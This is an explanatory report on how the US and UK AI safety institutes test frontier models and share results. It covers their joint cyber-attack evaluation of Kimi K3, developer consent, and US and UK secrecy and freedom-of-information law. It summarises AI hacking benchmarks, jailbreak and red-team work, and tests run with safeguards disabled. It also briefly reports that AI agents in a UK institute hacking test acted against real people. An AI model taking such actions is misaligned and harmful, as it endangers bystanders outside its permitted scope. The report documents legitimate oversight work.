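The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July, so they tested a model that was publicly available but not yet downloadable. They assessed only its ability to carry out cyber-attacks, using two tests described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

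ExploitBench is a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives the model a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The test includes 41 flaws, all from after 2023. The stages run from reproducing a crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 began with access to the network and made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process.

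The institutes compared Kimi K3 with the leading American models and with GLM-5.2, which was the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June. The table shows the average for the leading American models. The American models' ExploitBench score comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage. GLM-5.2's score of zero for code execution comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

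| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the American models on both tests but ahead of GLM-5.2. The institutes ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably do not explain its lower scores.

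The assessment also places the models on a common scale of hacking ability, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with an even chance at a task would have about a 91% chance if it were 400 points stronger. Kimi K3's position on this scale is less certain than the others' because it is based only on ExploitBench.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, a more worrying result than the averages. The two strongest American models had succeeded in six and seven out of ten, but those models are closed, so their developers can monitor users and cut them off. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding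 at least once. However, a single success is weak evidence for that rate, and the simulated network was an easy target, with no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that its builders had deliberately left.

The institutes attributed the whole assessment to both of them and did not say which one ran each test. The Decoder credits the US institute with the analysis of the models on the common scale, and NIST credits it with the ExploitBench charts. The UK institute builds its own simulated networks, so it probably built The Last Ones. But a credit on a chart does not establish who ran the test, and either institute could have used the other's tools. The 2024 reports were much clearer about who ran which test.

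### Why an open-weight model is easier to test together

Each institute gets access to an unreleased American model through an agreement with its developer, who may not want the results shared further. Each can access a public model like Kimi K3 without relying on the other, and there is no launch date to protect. Once the weights are released, both institutes can run identical copies on their own computers and remove the refusals themselves, so they do not need a reduced-safeguard version from the company.

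The politics are also easier, because assessing rival countries' AI systems is part of the US institute's mandate, and a finding that a Chinese model trails the American ones does not embarrass any American company.

The institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, so they had only some of these advantages. They ran a limited selection of tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" and did not elaborate. One possible reason is that whoever runs a model can read what testers send it, including private test questions. AISI, the UK institute, said in a July post that it planned to run its usual tests on Kimi K3 after the weights came out. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released them under a custom licence. By late October AISI had not published a follow-up.

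The assessment also depended partly on American developers. Ordinary customers cannot switch off a closed model's safeguards, so at least one institute must have had special access to the American models in the comparison. Those models were already on the market, so the developers were presumably less worried about who saw the scores.

The American and British institutes do not usually test open-weight models together, even though there are no obstacles to doing so. According to NIST, the US institute assessed Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking without its British counterpart. Both institutes tested the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but they published their results separately. The British study found that these two models performed as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.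 Neither institute has explained why it made an exception for Kimi K3.

### Less publication or less cooperation

The table lists every evaluation since 2024 that the two institutes published jointly or that both described as a collaboration.

| Published | Subject | Tested before release? | Who published the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Both institutes |
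| December 2024 | o1 | Yes | Both institutes |
| September 2025 | Anthropic's classifiers | Yes, and after | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 safeguards | Yes, and after | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | No | Both institutes |

The institutes' lists of publications support this. The UK institute's list, on the AISI website, runs to late October 2026 and includes three joint evaluations with the US institute, of Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3. NIST's list for the US institute, as of late November, has the same three. Every other evaluation of a named model on that list since o1 is of a Chinese model.

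Despite its silence, the US institute has continued to test American models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, many times the number it has published. That month it also announced renegotiated agreements under which it evaluates models before their release, according to NIST.

The UK institute has also continued to publish results on American models by itself. In November 2025 it described tests of a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and in 2026 it reported on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, had broken into a hardened simulated network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) names an American security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as helpers, but not the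 US institute.

The US institute accounts for most of the fall in publication. A joint report needs both institutes to publish, so the US institute's reluctance to publish would be enough to end joint reports on American models, even if the two were still exchanging results every week.

Some evidence suggests that the two institutes still exchange results. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the UK institute among the US institute's partners under memoranda of understanding, alongside AI developers and an American government agency. It named "confidential sharing of evaluation results" as one benefit of these memoranda. However, the presentation gave one set of benefits for the whole group, so the phrase may refer mainly to developers. If it does cover the UK institute, the absence of public reports is to be expected. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test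 latest AI models, minister says*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also said in October 2026 that the UK institute was working with the US government on assessing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

More recent evidence suggests that cooperation has declined. Anthropic gave American testers access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026 but told the UK institute that no organisation outside the United States had it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The two countries therefore could not test the model jointly before release. Later that month, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from British testers. Separately, the UK institute reported in August that its AI agents had acted against real people during a hacking test. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind in response and resumed most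 of its work around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic's refusal, the White House request and the pause all came in the second half of 2026, so they cannot explain why no joint report on an unreleased model appeared in the year and a half after o1. The institutes may have kept exchanging results in confidence during that period, or each may have dealt with the developers alone. The public record is consistent with either explanation. No published document shows either institute receiving the other's results on an unreleased American model after December 2024.

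## What developers consent to

Suppose the UK institute finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a virus. The US institute could learn the same thing from its own tests, from the UK institute in confidence, or from public reports after the launch. The developer has some say in each case, but what it agrees to varies, and so does how much the US institute can check for itself.

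### Three routes to the same finding

| Route | Whose permission | What the second institute can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dealings | The developer's, given to each institute | Whatever its own access allows | The developer can admit one institute and refuse the other |
| Onward sharing | The developer's and the first institute's | Only what the first institute sends | Gaps in the first institute's access carry over |
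| Publication | The publisher's, plus the developer's for anything confidential | The published method and, after launch, the public model | It comes late and omits sensitive details |

The second institute gains the most by dealing with the developer separately, because it can then choose its own tests, repeat one that gives a surprising result, and try a stronger attack. The institutes can also help each other by sharing their own methods, as the UK institute did in 2024 with a private jailbreak. Using the same software helps too, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes already use Inspect, the UK institute's open-source evaluation software.

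Difficulty arises when two institutes test the same model and get different results. If American attacks succeed 30% of the time and British ones 60%, the two teams may have had different versions of the model or faced different filters, or one team may have been more skilled. To find out, they would have to compare transcripts and details of their access. A developer that lets both institutes test its model has not necessarily agreed to this onward sharing.

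Onward sharing on its own suits an institute that has no access or too few staff. The one documented case is the British transfer of results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Anthropic described the transfer in its model card, so it had presumably agreed, but it did not publish the terms. A developer may consent narrowly, for example by letting an institute pass on a score but not the transcripts behind it, or letting the recipient read a document but not forward it to a third government.

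A recipient with full transcripts can look for grading errors, though it cannot test the model. If a recipient that had no contract with the developer leaked the information, the developer would probably have to complain to the institute that shared it.

Publishing a report requires no arrangement between the institutes. Once the model is on sale, the second institute can rerun any public test, such as the Cybench hacking challenges, but not private ones, though the released version may differ from the one in the report. The report may also come late and omit findings the second institute wanted. For example, the report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came four weeks after the launch and left out the UK institute's biology findings. Hostile governments can also read a published report, so its writers have to leave out anything they would withhold from an enemy, even if they would share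 it with an ally.

### What the agreements disclose about allies

The US institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. When NIST announced them, it wrote that the US institute planned to collaborate closely with the UK institute in giving both companies feedback on safety improvements. This is the clearest public sign that an American agreement allowed for an ally's involvement. But it describes a plan, and two institutes can coordinate their advice without showing each other all the evidence. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements also covered joint safety assessments, but "joint" may mean only that the company and the US institute worked together.

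According to Edwards, the US institute's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI built on earlier ones that the parties had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments before and after a model's release. They also let evaluators from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the US government.

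The developers have therefore accepted fairly wide sharing inside one government. Neither Edwards nor The Decoder mentions a foreign government. The renegotiation may have ended the British role, left it unchanged, or moved it into a clause nobody has publicised.

Public accounts of the UK institute's partnerships are even less detailed. The Indian Express describes voluntary agreements under which major developers provide models before deployment, but does not mention whether the institute may share anything with the US government. The founding paper's commitment to share test results abroad is British policy and cannot release the institute from a confidentiality promise to a company.

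Anthropic and OpenAI both received the institutes' initial findings before their model launches in 2024, so they had a chance to point out errors or trade secrets before publication. It is not public whether they could demand changes or stop publication. The UK institute has continued to publish results on both companies' models, so neither company can be opposed to publication in general. This makes it somewhat more likely that the US institute is choosing not to publish, although its contracts could be stricter than the UK institute's.

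The agreements themselves appear to be unpublished in both countries. Without the texts, outsiders cannot tell:

- whether an institute may tell an ally that it is testing a particular model;
- whether permission to share a result extends to transcripts, safeguard documents or the model itself;
- whether the recipient may publish the information, pass it on or give it to a regulator;
- whether the developer can delay or veto a report;
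- whether the developer can withdraw its permission later, and what happens to copies if it does.

An ordinary commercial confidentiality agreement forbids disclosure to third parties unless the owner consents. If the institutes' agreements with developers follow that pattern, an agreement that does not mention allies forbids sharing with them unless the institute asks the developer for consent each time.

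### Microsoft's parallel agreements

Microsoft made a separate agreement with each institute in 2026. Its agreement with the US institute covers methods for adversarial assessment, which means looking for a system's unexpected behaviours, potential misuses and failures. The two plan to develop shared frameworks, datasets and procedures that other testers can reproduce, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

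The British agreement covers research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. It also covers "societal resilience", including how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts. The American agreement has no equivalent provision. The two institutes could therefore each have full permission from the same company and still learn different things. If the British researchers found that a Microsoft chatbot handled distressed users badly, the US institute's agreement would give it no obvious way to discover this.

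Microsoft also plans to share its testing priorities and methods with other countries' institutes through the Network. This is a much smaller commitment than handing over a model. A method for testing chatbots can be shared with a dozen governments without revealing anything about an unreleased product, but that product's test results would reveal something about it. ITPro does not mention permission for either institute to send the other its results. Microsoft promised to share what it learns from the partnerships, but it would choose which lessons to report.

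ITPro first says that Google and xAI also agreed to give their models to both institutes. But the rest of the article describes only Microsoft's British agreement, and Edwards and The Decoder report American agreements for Google and xAI. Google evidently deals with both governments, because Britain's AI minister confirmed in October that the UK institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon. It is less clear whether xAI does.

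### Why developers agree or refuse

One reason for developers to agree is that the institutes have knowledge the companies lack. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told ITPro that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by the institutes and the agencies they work with. A company can measure how often its model answers questions about weapons, but it would struggle to find out on its own whether the answers would work.

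Developers also get free security research. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent within a day of hearing about the US institute's attack, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. A company that cooperates can also argue that governments don't need to force it to.

Refusals are harder to explain because the companies have said less about them. In May 2024 a committee of MPs was already concerned about reports that the UK institute could not get some models for pre-deployment tests, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The companies had agreed to such tests at the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier. Judging by their interests, they may have several reasons to hold back, not all of which are reasons to oppose onward sharing.

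American and British law protect a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer has a legal as well as a commercial reason to control who receives one. A careful company lawyer would find it hard to accept an open-ended permission to pass information to "allies", but easier to accept one that names the recipient and the document and bans forwarding.

Security may also be a reason to share findings onward rather than grant a second round of access to the model, because a summary of results carries far less risk than the model itself. After the UK institute's accident in August 2026, when its agents acted against real people during a test, any developer has good reason to ask how a recipient would contain a model.

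A developer may also favour onward sharing because it can allow an earlier launch. If two institutes each need two weeks and the developer can support only one at a time, the tests take four weeks. The developer can shorten this by supporting both at once, which takes more engineers, or by letting one institute test and send its findings to the other. With the second option, nobody checks the first institute's work before launch.

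Testing becomes harder to accommodate as more governments ask for it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain, and a developer could hardly give each of them two weeks with every model. In February 2026 Ginny Badanes of Microsoft told a parliamentary committee that she worried about governments' "variety of approaches", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Rob Sherman of Meta said his company does not build separate models for different countries. Both were discussing regulation in general rather than requests for testing. Still, if every country gets the same model, it makes little sense for each to repeat the same test.

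The last worry is that a regulator will use what a company discloses against it. An Australian parliamentary committee has proposed a partial protection. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's summary, *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), companies would have to tell certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity, but regulators could not use this information to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish whatever they found. The rule would bind only Australian regulators. If Australia passed the information to Britain, the developer would need the same limit in the terms of the transfer or in British law.

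### How far consent carried in October 2026

On 13 October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned the four companies and the officials who rely on their consent. In its invitation, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the committee asked whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing.

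Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole regime was voluntary for now, according to the news site Infobae. Henry de Zoete, the director of the UK institute, acknowledged that the institute could not stop a release even if it thought the model dangerous, and explained that it does not certify models. So a developer that lets the institute test its model has not agreed to act on the findings.

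OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon promised that the company would immediately investigate a warning from the UK institute or the British intelligence agencies. It could then halt training or deployment, or decide against release. Lord Booth-Smith, representing Anthropic, promised to withdraw a model if any of these bodies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both qualified their promises, saying they do not always control a model that another company hosts.

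These promises are useful, but the developer decides whether the evidence is convincing. An institute that has tested a model can show the developer the prompt and the answer, and repeat the experiment. If onward sharing has given an institute only an ally's summary, it would have trouble convincing anyone, and it might not have permission to reveal that it had seen the summary.

The companies disagreed about binding rules. Booth-Smith wanted them and thought voluntary commitments were insufficient. Duff Gordon wanted some compulsory elements, starting with incident reporting. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind did not endorse a binding legal framework when asked directly, and said his company's priority was working on standards. Sherman, for Meta, pointed out that Britain already had sector regulators.

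Support from OpenAI and Anthropic does not settle whether binding rules are a good idea. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that wealthy companies can afford expensive independent tests more easily than others, so such rules could strengthen OpenAI's position. But the disagreement shows the weakness of relying on consent. A regime that works with the two most willing companies may fail with a third, and an unsafe model from that company would do just as much harm.

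Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, took the hearing as proof that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. Infobae reports that he had wanted to use the hearing to make that point, so his verdict is less informative than the officials' answers. He added in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act.

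### Should access be compulsory?

The British government seemed closer to a decision in January 2025, when it agreed that AI needed its own legislation and planned to consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. It also planned to give the UK institute a statutory basis, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The stated aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers, so the statute would not necessarily have made access compulsory. When an MP asked that October about mandating pre-deployment tests, the AI minister replied that the institute worked "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested over 30 models, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records.

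The main argument for compelling developers to provide access is that voluntary access is unreliable. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models. The UK institute regained access within 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, but no British law had guaranteed that it would. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told reporters that anyone reliant on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

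The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published five weeks after the hearing, concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about safety. Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But each developer applies its own threshold and judges whether its models meet it, according to the summary of the evidence in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

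The case for cooperation is that willing companies reveal more. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased safeguards and internal guidance and met its testers about once a week. A law requiring all of this would be hard to write. A company under a legal duty might provide only what the law listed, such as a login to the finished model, and refer further questions to its lawyers. Cooperation has also given the institute early access to models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

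This argument is weaker than it first appears because it rests on comparing the best voluntary access with the most grudging compulsory access. Voluntary access can also be shallow or absent, and a law can require deep access. The Australian committee, for example, wants evaluators embedded in the companies, with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. The Australian government announced in November 2026 that it would make independent evaluation mandatory and create a regulator to enforce it. Neither proposal is law yet, so nobody can say whether companies would give embedded evaluators candid answers.

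The British committee proposes a new regulator, separate from the UK institute, that could require independent verification of a company's safety claims and delay or prohibit a release. The institute would supply technical evidence. This division could keep conversations between testers and developers frank, but only up to a point, because developers will be less frank if they expect their answers to reach the regulator. The plan would work better with a rule like the Australian one on what a regulator may do with disclosures. Requiring a minimum of access by law and letting companies offer more looks sounder than relying entirely on either law or goodwill.

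Compulsion would also be of limited use to a country like Britain. The committee's own report notes that companies in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if Washington then barred an American company from showing the model to foreign testers, the company could obey both governments by not selling it in Britain until Washington lifted the ban. British users would go without the model, and British testers would still not have seen it. On 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for independent experts to assess how well companies manage risks. He also offered companies the UK institute's help in evaluating their models, but they can decline it.

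A law that compels access also does not automatically permit onward sharing. If British testers obtained a model under such a law, they would still need authority to send their results to Washington or Canberra, and Parliament would have to decide whether the developer could object. The British committee wants ministers to make cooperation on model access one of their aims for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

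The Australian committee suggests that companies training their models abroad could meet Australian requirements through the network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. If Australia accepted the UK institute's evaluation in place of its own, its regulator would need to see enough of the results to rely on them. The developer would have a good reason to let the UK institute share them, since refusing would mean going through a second evaluation.

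## What secrecy law lets an institute pass to an ally

An American official who passes on a company's secrets without authority commits a crime, whereas in Britain the company would usually have to sue. The company's permission removes most of the legal risk in both countries.

It is easy to run three questions together:

- May the official disclose the information?
- Must the recipient keep it secret?
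- Can a member of the public obtain it from the recipient?

A freedom of information law deals only with public requests. It may let an American agency refuse to give a document to a journalist, but it does not determine whether an official can send that document to a British institute. An American ban on disclosure by American officials also does not bind the British official who receives it. No court appears to have applied these rules to an exchange between AI institutes, so how they would apply has to be inferred from their texts and older cases.

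### The American ban on disclosure

The main American restriction is the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905). It prohibits all federal officers and employees from disclosing, "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law", information that they receive through their work and that concerns a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or style of work, among other things. Offenders lose their jobs and can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

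The Act has no exception for allies or for disclosures made in confidence. Under its plain wording, showing a developer's document to one British colleague is a disclosure, just as publishing it would be.

In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency's regulation can make a disclosure "authorized by law", but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make that regulation. An agency's general power to manage its own records was not enough. This implies that a general power to work with foreign laboratories, or a policy in favour of sharing, would not be enough either.

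President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), probably does not help an institute share information with an ally. It lets developers give the government access to their strongest models, under confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get them. Developers and the government may choose these partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. They might choose an allied institute, but the order does not mention allied governments, and agencies must carry it out consistently with existing law.

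The Trade Secrets Act does not mention the company's consent, but consent very likely protects an official from conviction. Prosecutors must prove that the official knew agency policy, regulation or law forbade the disclosure, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived section of its manual for prosecutors. An official with the developer's written permission and her own lawyers' approval could hardly have known that. This is an inference, but a fairly safe one. Without permission, good intentions would not be a defense, because the Act does not require intent to cause harm.

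The developer cannot sue under the Act itself, as the Supreme Court also held in *Chrysler*. It can ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose, but this helps only if the developer learns of the decision in time.

### What the public can get from an American agency

Anyone, including a foreigner, can request records under the American Freedom of Information Act. According to a Department of Justice guide, Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold two kinds of business information. The first is trade secrets, which the federal appeals court in Washington defines narrowly. The second is commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person and that is privileged or confidential. A developer's description of its safeguards would fit most easily into the second kind.

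The leading case on the word "confidential" arose when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, sought data on how much individual shops received in food stamp payments. Lower courts had long asked whether releasing such data would cause "substantial competitive harm". The Supreme Court dropped that test, according to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

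A developer that supplies a document under a confidentiality agreement meets both conditions. It should still meet them if a second institute sees the document, because the Court said the first condition covers information that the owner keeps private "or at least closely held", and two government testers under a duty of secrecy are a small audience. This is again an inference, since the grocers' case did not involve a foreign recipient.

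Three justices would have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests, not just embarrassment. The majority's test does not require this, so a developer can more easily keep an embarrassing document from the public.

The Protect Democracy Project's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) summarises a separate provision of the Act as requiring agencies to release information unless doing so would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or another law prohibits disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act is one such law, and in *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987) the appeals court in Washington held that it covers at least everything in Exemption 4. For a developer's confidential document, the exemption and the criminal ban on disclosure therefore usually apply together. The 2019 ruling probably widened both.

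In August 2026, Protect Democracy, an American campaign group, asked the Commerce Department and the White House science office for the full text of the government's new framework for reviewing models before release. It also asked which companies were participating and what the legal authority for the framework was. The White House had announced that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents. If the framework has terms on sharing with allies, they are not public.

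An institute's own results are harder to withhold than a developer's documents, because Exemption 4 requires that the agency obtained the information from a person. According to Department of Justice training slides (2023), a company's information keeps its status when an agency summarises or reformulates it. The US institute's summary of a safeguard document would therefore remain protected. But a score from the institute's own test is new information that the developer may never have had. The developer could argue that the score still came from the company because it came from the company's model. That question is not settled, so the institute would be safer with a second legal ground for refusal.

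According to the slides, foreign governments also count as persons under Exemption 4. A confidential British score on a commercial model could therefore qualify for the exemption once a US agency received it, even if an identical American score did not. A jailbreak written by British officials is less likely to qualify because it is hard to see as commercial information.

### Cooperative research agreements

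A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, would give both the document and the score clearer protection. Under this kind of contract, a federal laboratory and an outside partner contribute staff, equipment or other resources to specified research. The partner may contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the partner. The rules are in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*.

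The statute bans all disclosure of confidential business information that comes from the partner. The laboratory's director may protect results that the research itself produces for up to five years, including by exempting them from freedom of information requests, if they are of a kind that would have been confidential had they come from the partner. An agency can allow up to 30 years in total if the technology, such as nuclear technology, needs that long to reach the market.

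This would remove the doubt about whether a test score was "obtained from a person". However, the protection is optional, and the statute lets the director decide what is appropriate. The director could presumably keep a score from the public and still let the UK institute see it, unless the agreement ruled that out.

It is not public whether the US institute's agreements with frontier developers are cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described such memoranda as not legally binding, but NIST did not describe them that way. In March 2026, NIST still listed AI developers as partners under memoranda. *CAISI Signs Agreements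 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST's May 2026 announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, does not give their legal form.

The institute does use CRADAs and publicly calls them that. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced one with a non-profit that builds software for testing models while the model or the test data stay confidential. The developers' agreements have a different label, which suggests that they were ordinary memoranda, at least before the renegotiation.

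An agreement may qualify as a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) even if it goes by another name, because the statutory definition covers "any agreement" with the right features. A developer could argue that a memorandum qualifies if the government supplies testers and the company supplies a model for joint research. That argument is weaker if the memorandum only sets up a general framework, because it may not specify any research. A company that wants the statute's protection would do better to ask for a CRADA by name.

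### The British duty of confidence

Britain has no direct equivalent of the Trade Secrets Act. The main restraint on a British official who holds a developer's document is the duty of confidence, which judges developed case by case. In *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers)* (1969), the court set out the usual elements of a claim. The information must be confidential in nature, the recipient must have received it in circumstances that imply a duty to keep it confidential, and someone must have used it without authorisation, normally to the owner's detriment.

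If the UK institute sent a safeguard document to Washington against the developer's wishes, the developer could ask a court for compensation or, if it knew in time, for an order to stop the transfer. The developer's consent would defeat the claim because the British duty, unlike the American statute, applies only to use without the owner's permission.

The duty also has a public interest defence. In *W v Egdell* (1990), a psychiatrist sent his report on a dangerous patient to the hospital and the Home Office against the patient's wishes. The Court of Appeal held that he was entitled to do so, partly because he told the responsible authorities rather than the press. By analogy, the UK institute might justify an urgent warning to its American counterpart about a model that could help cause mass casualties. The defence would cover what the Americans needed to act, but would hardly cover routine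 exchange of everything the institute held. The American Act contains no similar balancing test.

The duty of confidence also binds later recipients who know or ought to know that the information is confidential. If the UK institute received an American document marked as a developer's secret, it would therefore owe the developer this duty even without a contract between them. The developer might then have a claim in an English court over a leak, in addition to any complaint it made to the US institute.

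Criminal law applies more narrowly. Under section 3 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, Crown servants, including civil servants, and government contractors commit an offence if they make a damaging disclosure, without lawful authority, of confidential information obtained from another state. Damage includes endangering British interests abroad, and the information's confidentiality may be enough to show that disclosure was likely to cause such damage. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

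The rule on foreign confidences covers a safeguard document if the UK institute receives it from the American government, but not if the developer sends it directly. Other sections could protect the direct copy, for instance if it related to defence or intelligence, but they might not protect an ordinary description of a chatbot's filter.

A British official who sends information to an ally as part of his official duty has lawful authority under the Official Secrets Act 1989, but the developer could still sue the government for breach of confidence. The National Security Act 2023 made it a crime to disclose a trade secret without authority on behalf of a foreign power or to benefit one, and has no general exception for friendly powers. A prosecution over an exchange between two institutes is hard to imagine, but the offence is another reason to get the developer's permission in writing.

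Section 6 of the 1989 Act deals with British secrets that leak from an ally. If the US institute received British information on defence, security or international relations in confidence and somebody leaked it, a person who knowingly disclosed it further could commit an offence in Britain. The Act would usually not apply to someone in America who was neither British nor a Crown servant.

### What the public can get from the UK institute

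The UK institute is part of the Cabinet Office, so anyone in any country can request information from it under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Four of the Act's exemptions are particularly relevant.

| Section | What it covers | Public interest test |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 27 | Information whose release would harm foreign relations, and confidential information from another state | Yes |
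| 41 | Information obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence | None in the Act, but the duty of confidence has its own |
| 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would harm commercial interests | Yes |

Where the test applies, the institute can withhold information only if the public interest in doing so outweighs the public interest in release. A minister can certify that section 24 is needed, and the certificate is conclusive evidence of that unless someone successfully challenges it before a tribunal.

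Section 27 gives unusually broad protection to confidential information from other states. The institute can withhold it without showing that release would harm relations with the state that supplied it, although the public interest test still applies. Even information that is neither commercial nor classified counts as confidential if the other state supplied it in confidence or could reasonably expect secrecy in the circumstances.

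The American Freedom of Information Act has no general exemption for information that foreign governments share in confidence. A separate statute protects some unclassified foreign information held by defence and energy officials, but it does not cover the Commerce Department, which houses the US institute. A jailbreak method that the UK institute sent to its US counterpart could therefore be harder to withhold from a requester than one sent the other way.

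Section 41, like Exemption 4, only covers information that came from someone else. It would protect a developer's description of its safeguards but probably not the UK institute's own test scores. For those, the institute would rely on section 43 or 24. In a 2006 case about Derry City Council's agreement with Ryanair, a tribunal decided that a contract an authority had negotiated was not information "obtained" from the other party. By the same reasoning, section 41 would not normally protect the whole of an agreement between the UK institute and a developer. It might cover technical details in the agreement, and other exemptions might cover the rest.

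### What a non-binding memorandum changes

The April 2024 memorandum leaves existing laws and contracts in force, according to the UK government's summary, so it could not permit a disclosure that they forbid. An American court would be unlikely to treat a statement of intent between two governments as authorisation under the Trade Secrets Act.

A non-binding document can still affect how the law applies. Suppose the US and UK institutes agree in such a document to keep each other's results confidential, and the US institute then sends the UK institute a score. The US institute could not sue for a breach the way it might under a contract, but the document is good evidence of the terms on which the UK institute received the score. Those terms help decide whether section 27 applies to a freedom of information request for the score and whether leaking it could be an offence under the Official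 Secrets Act.

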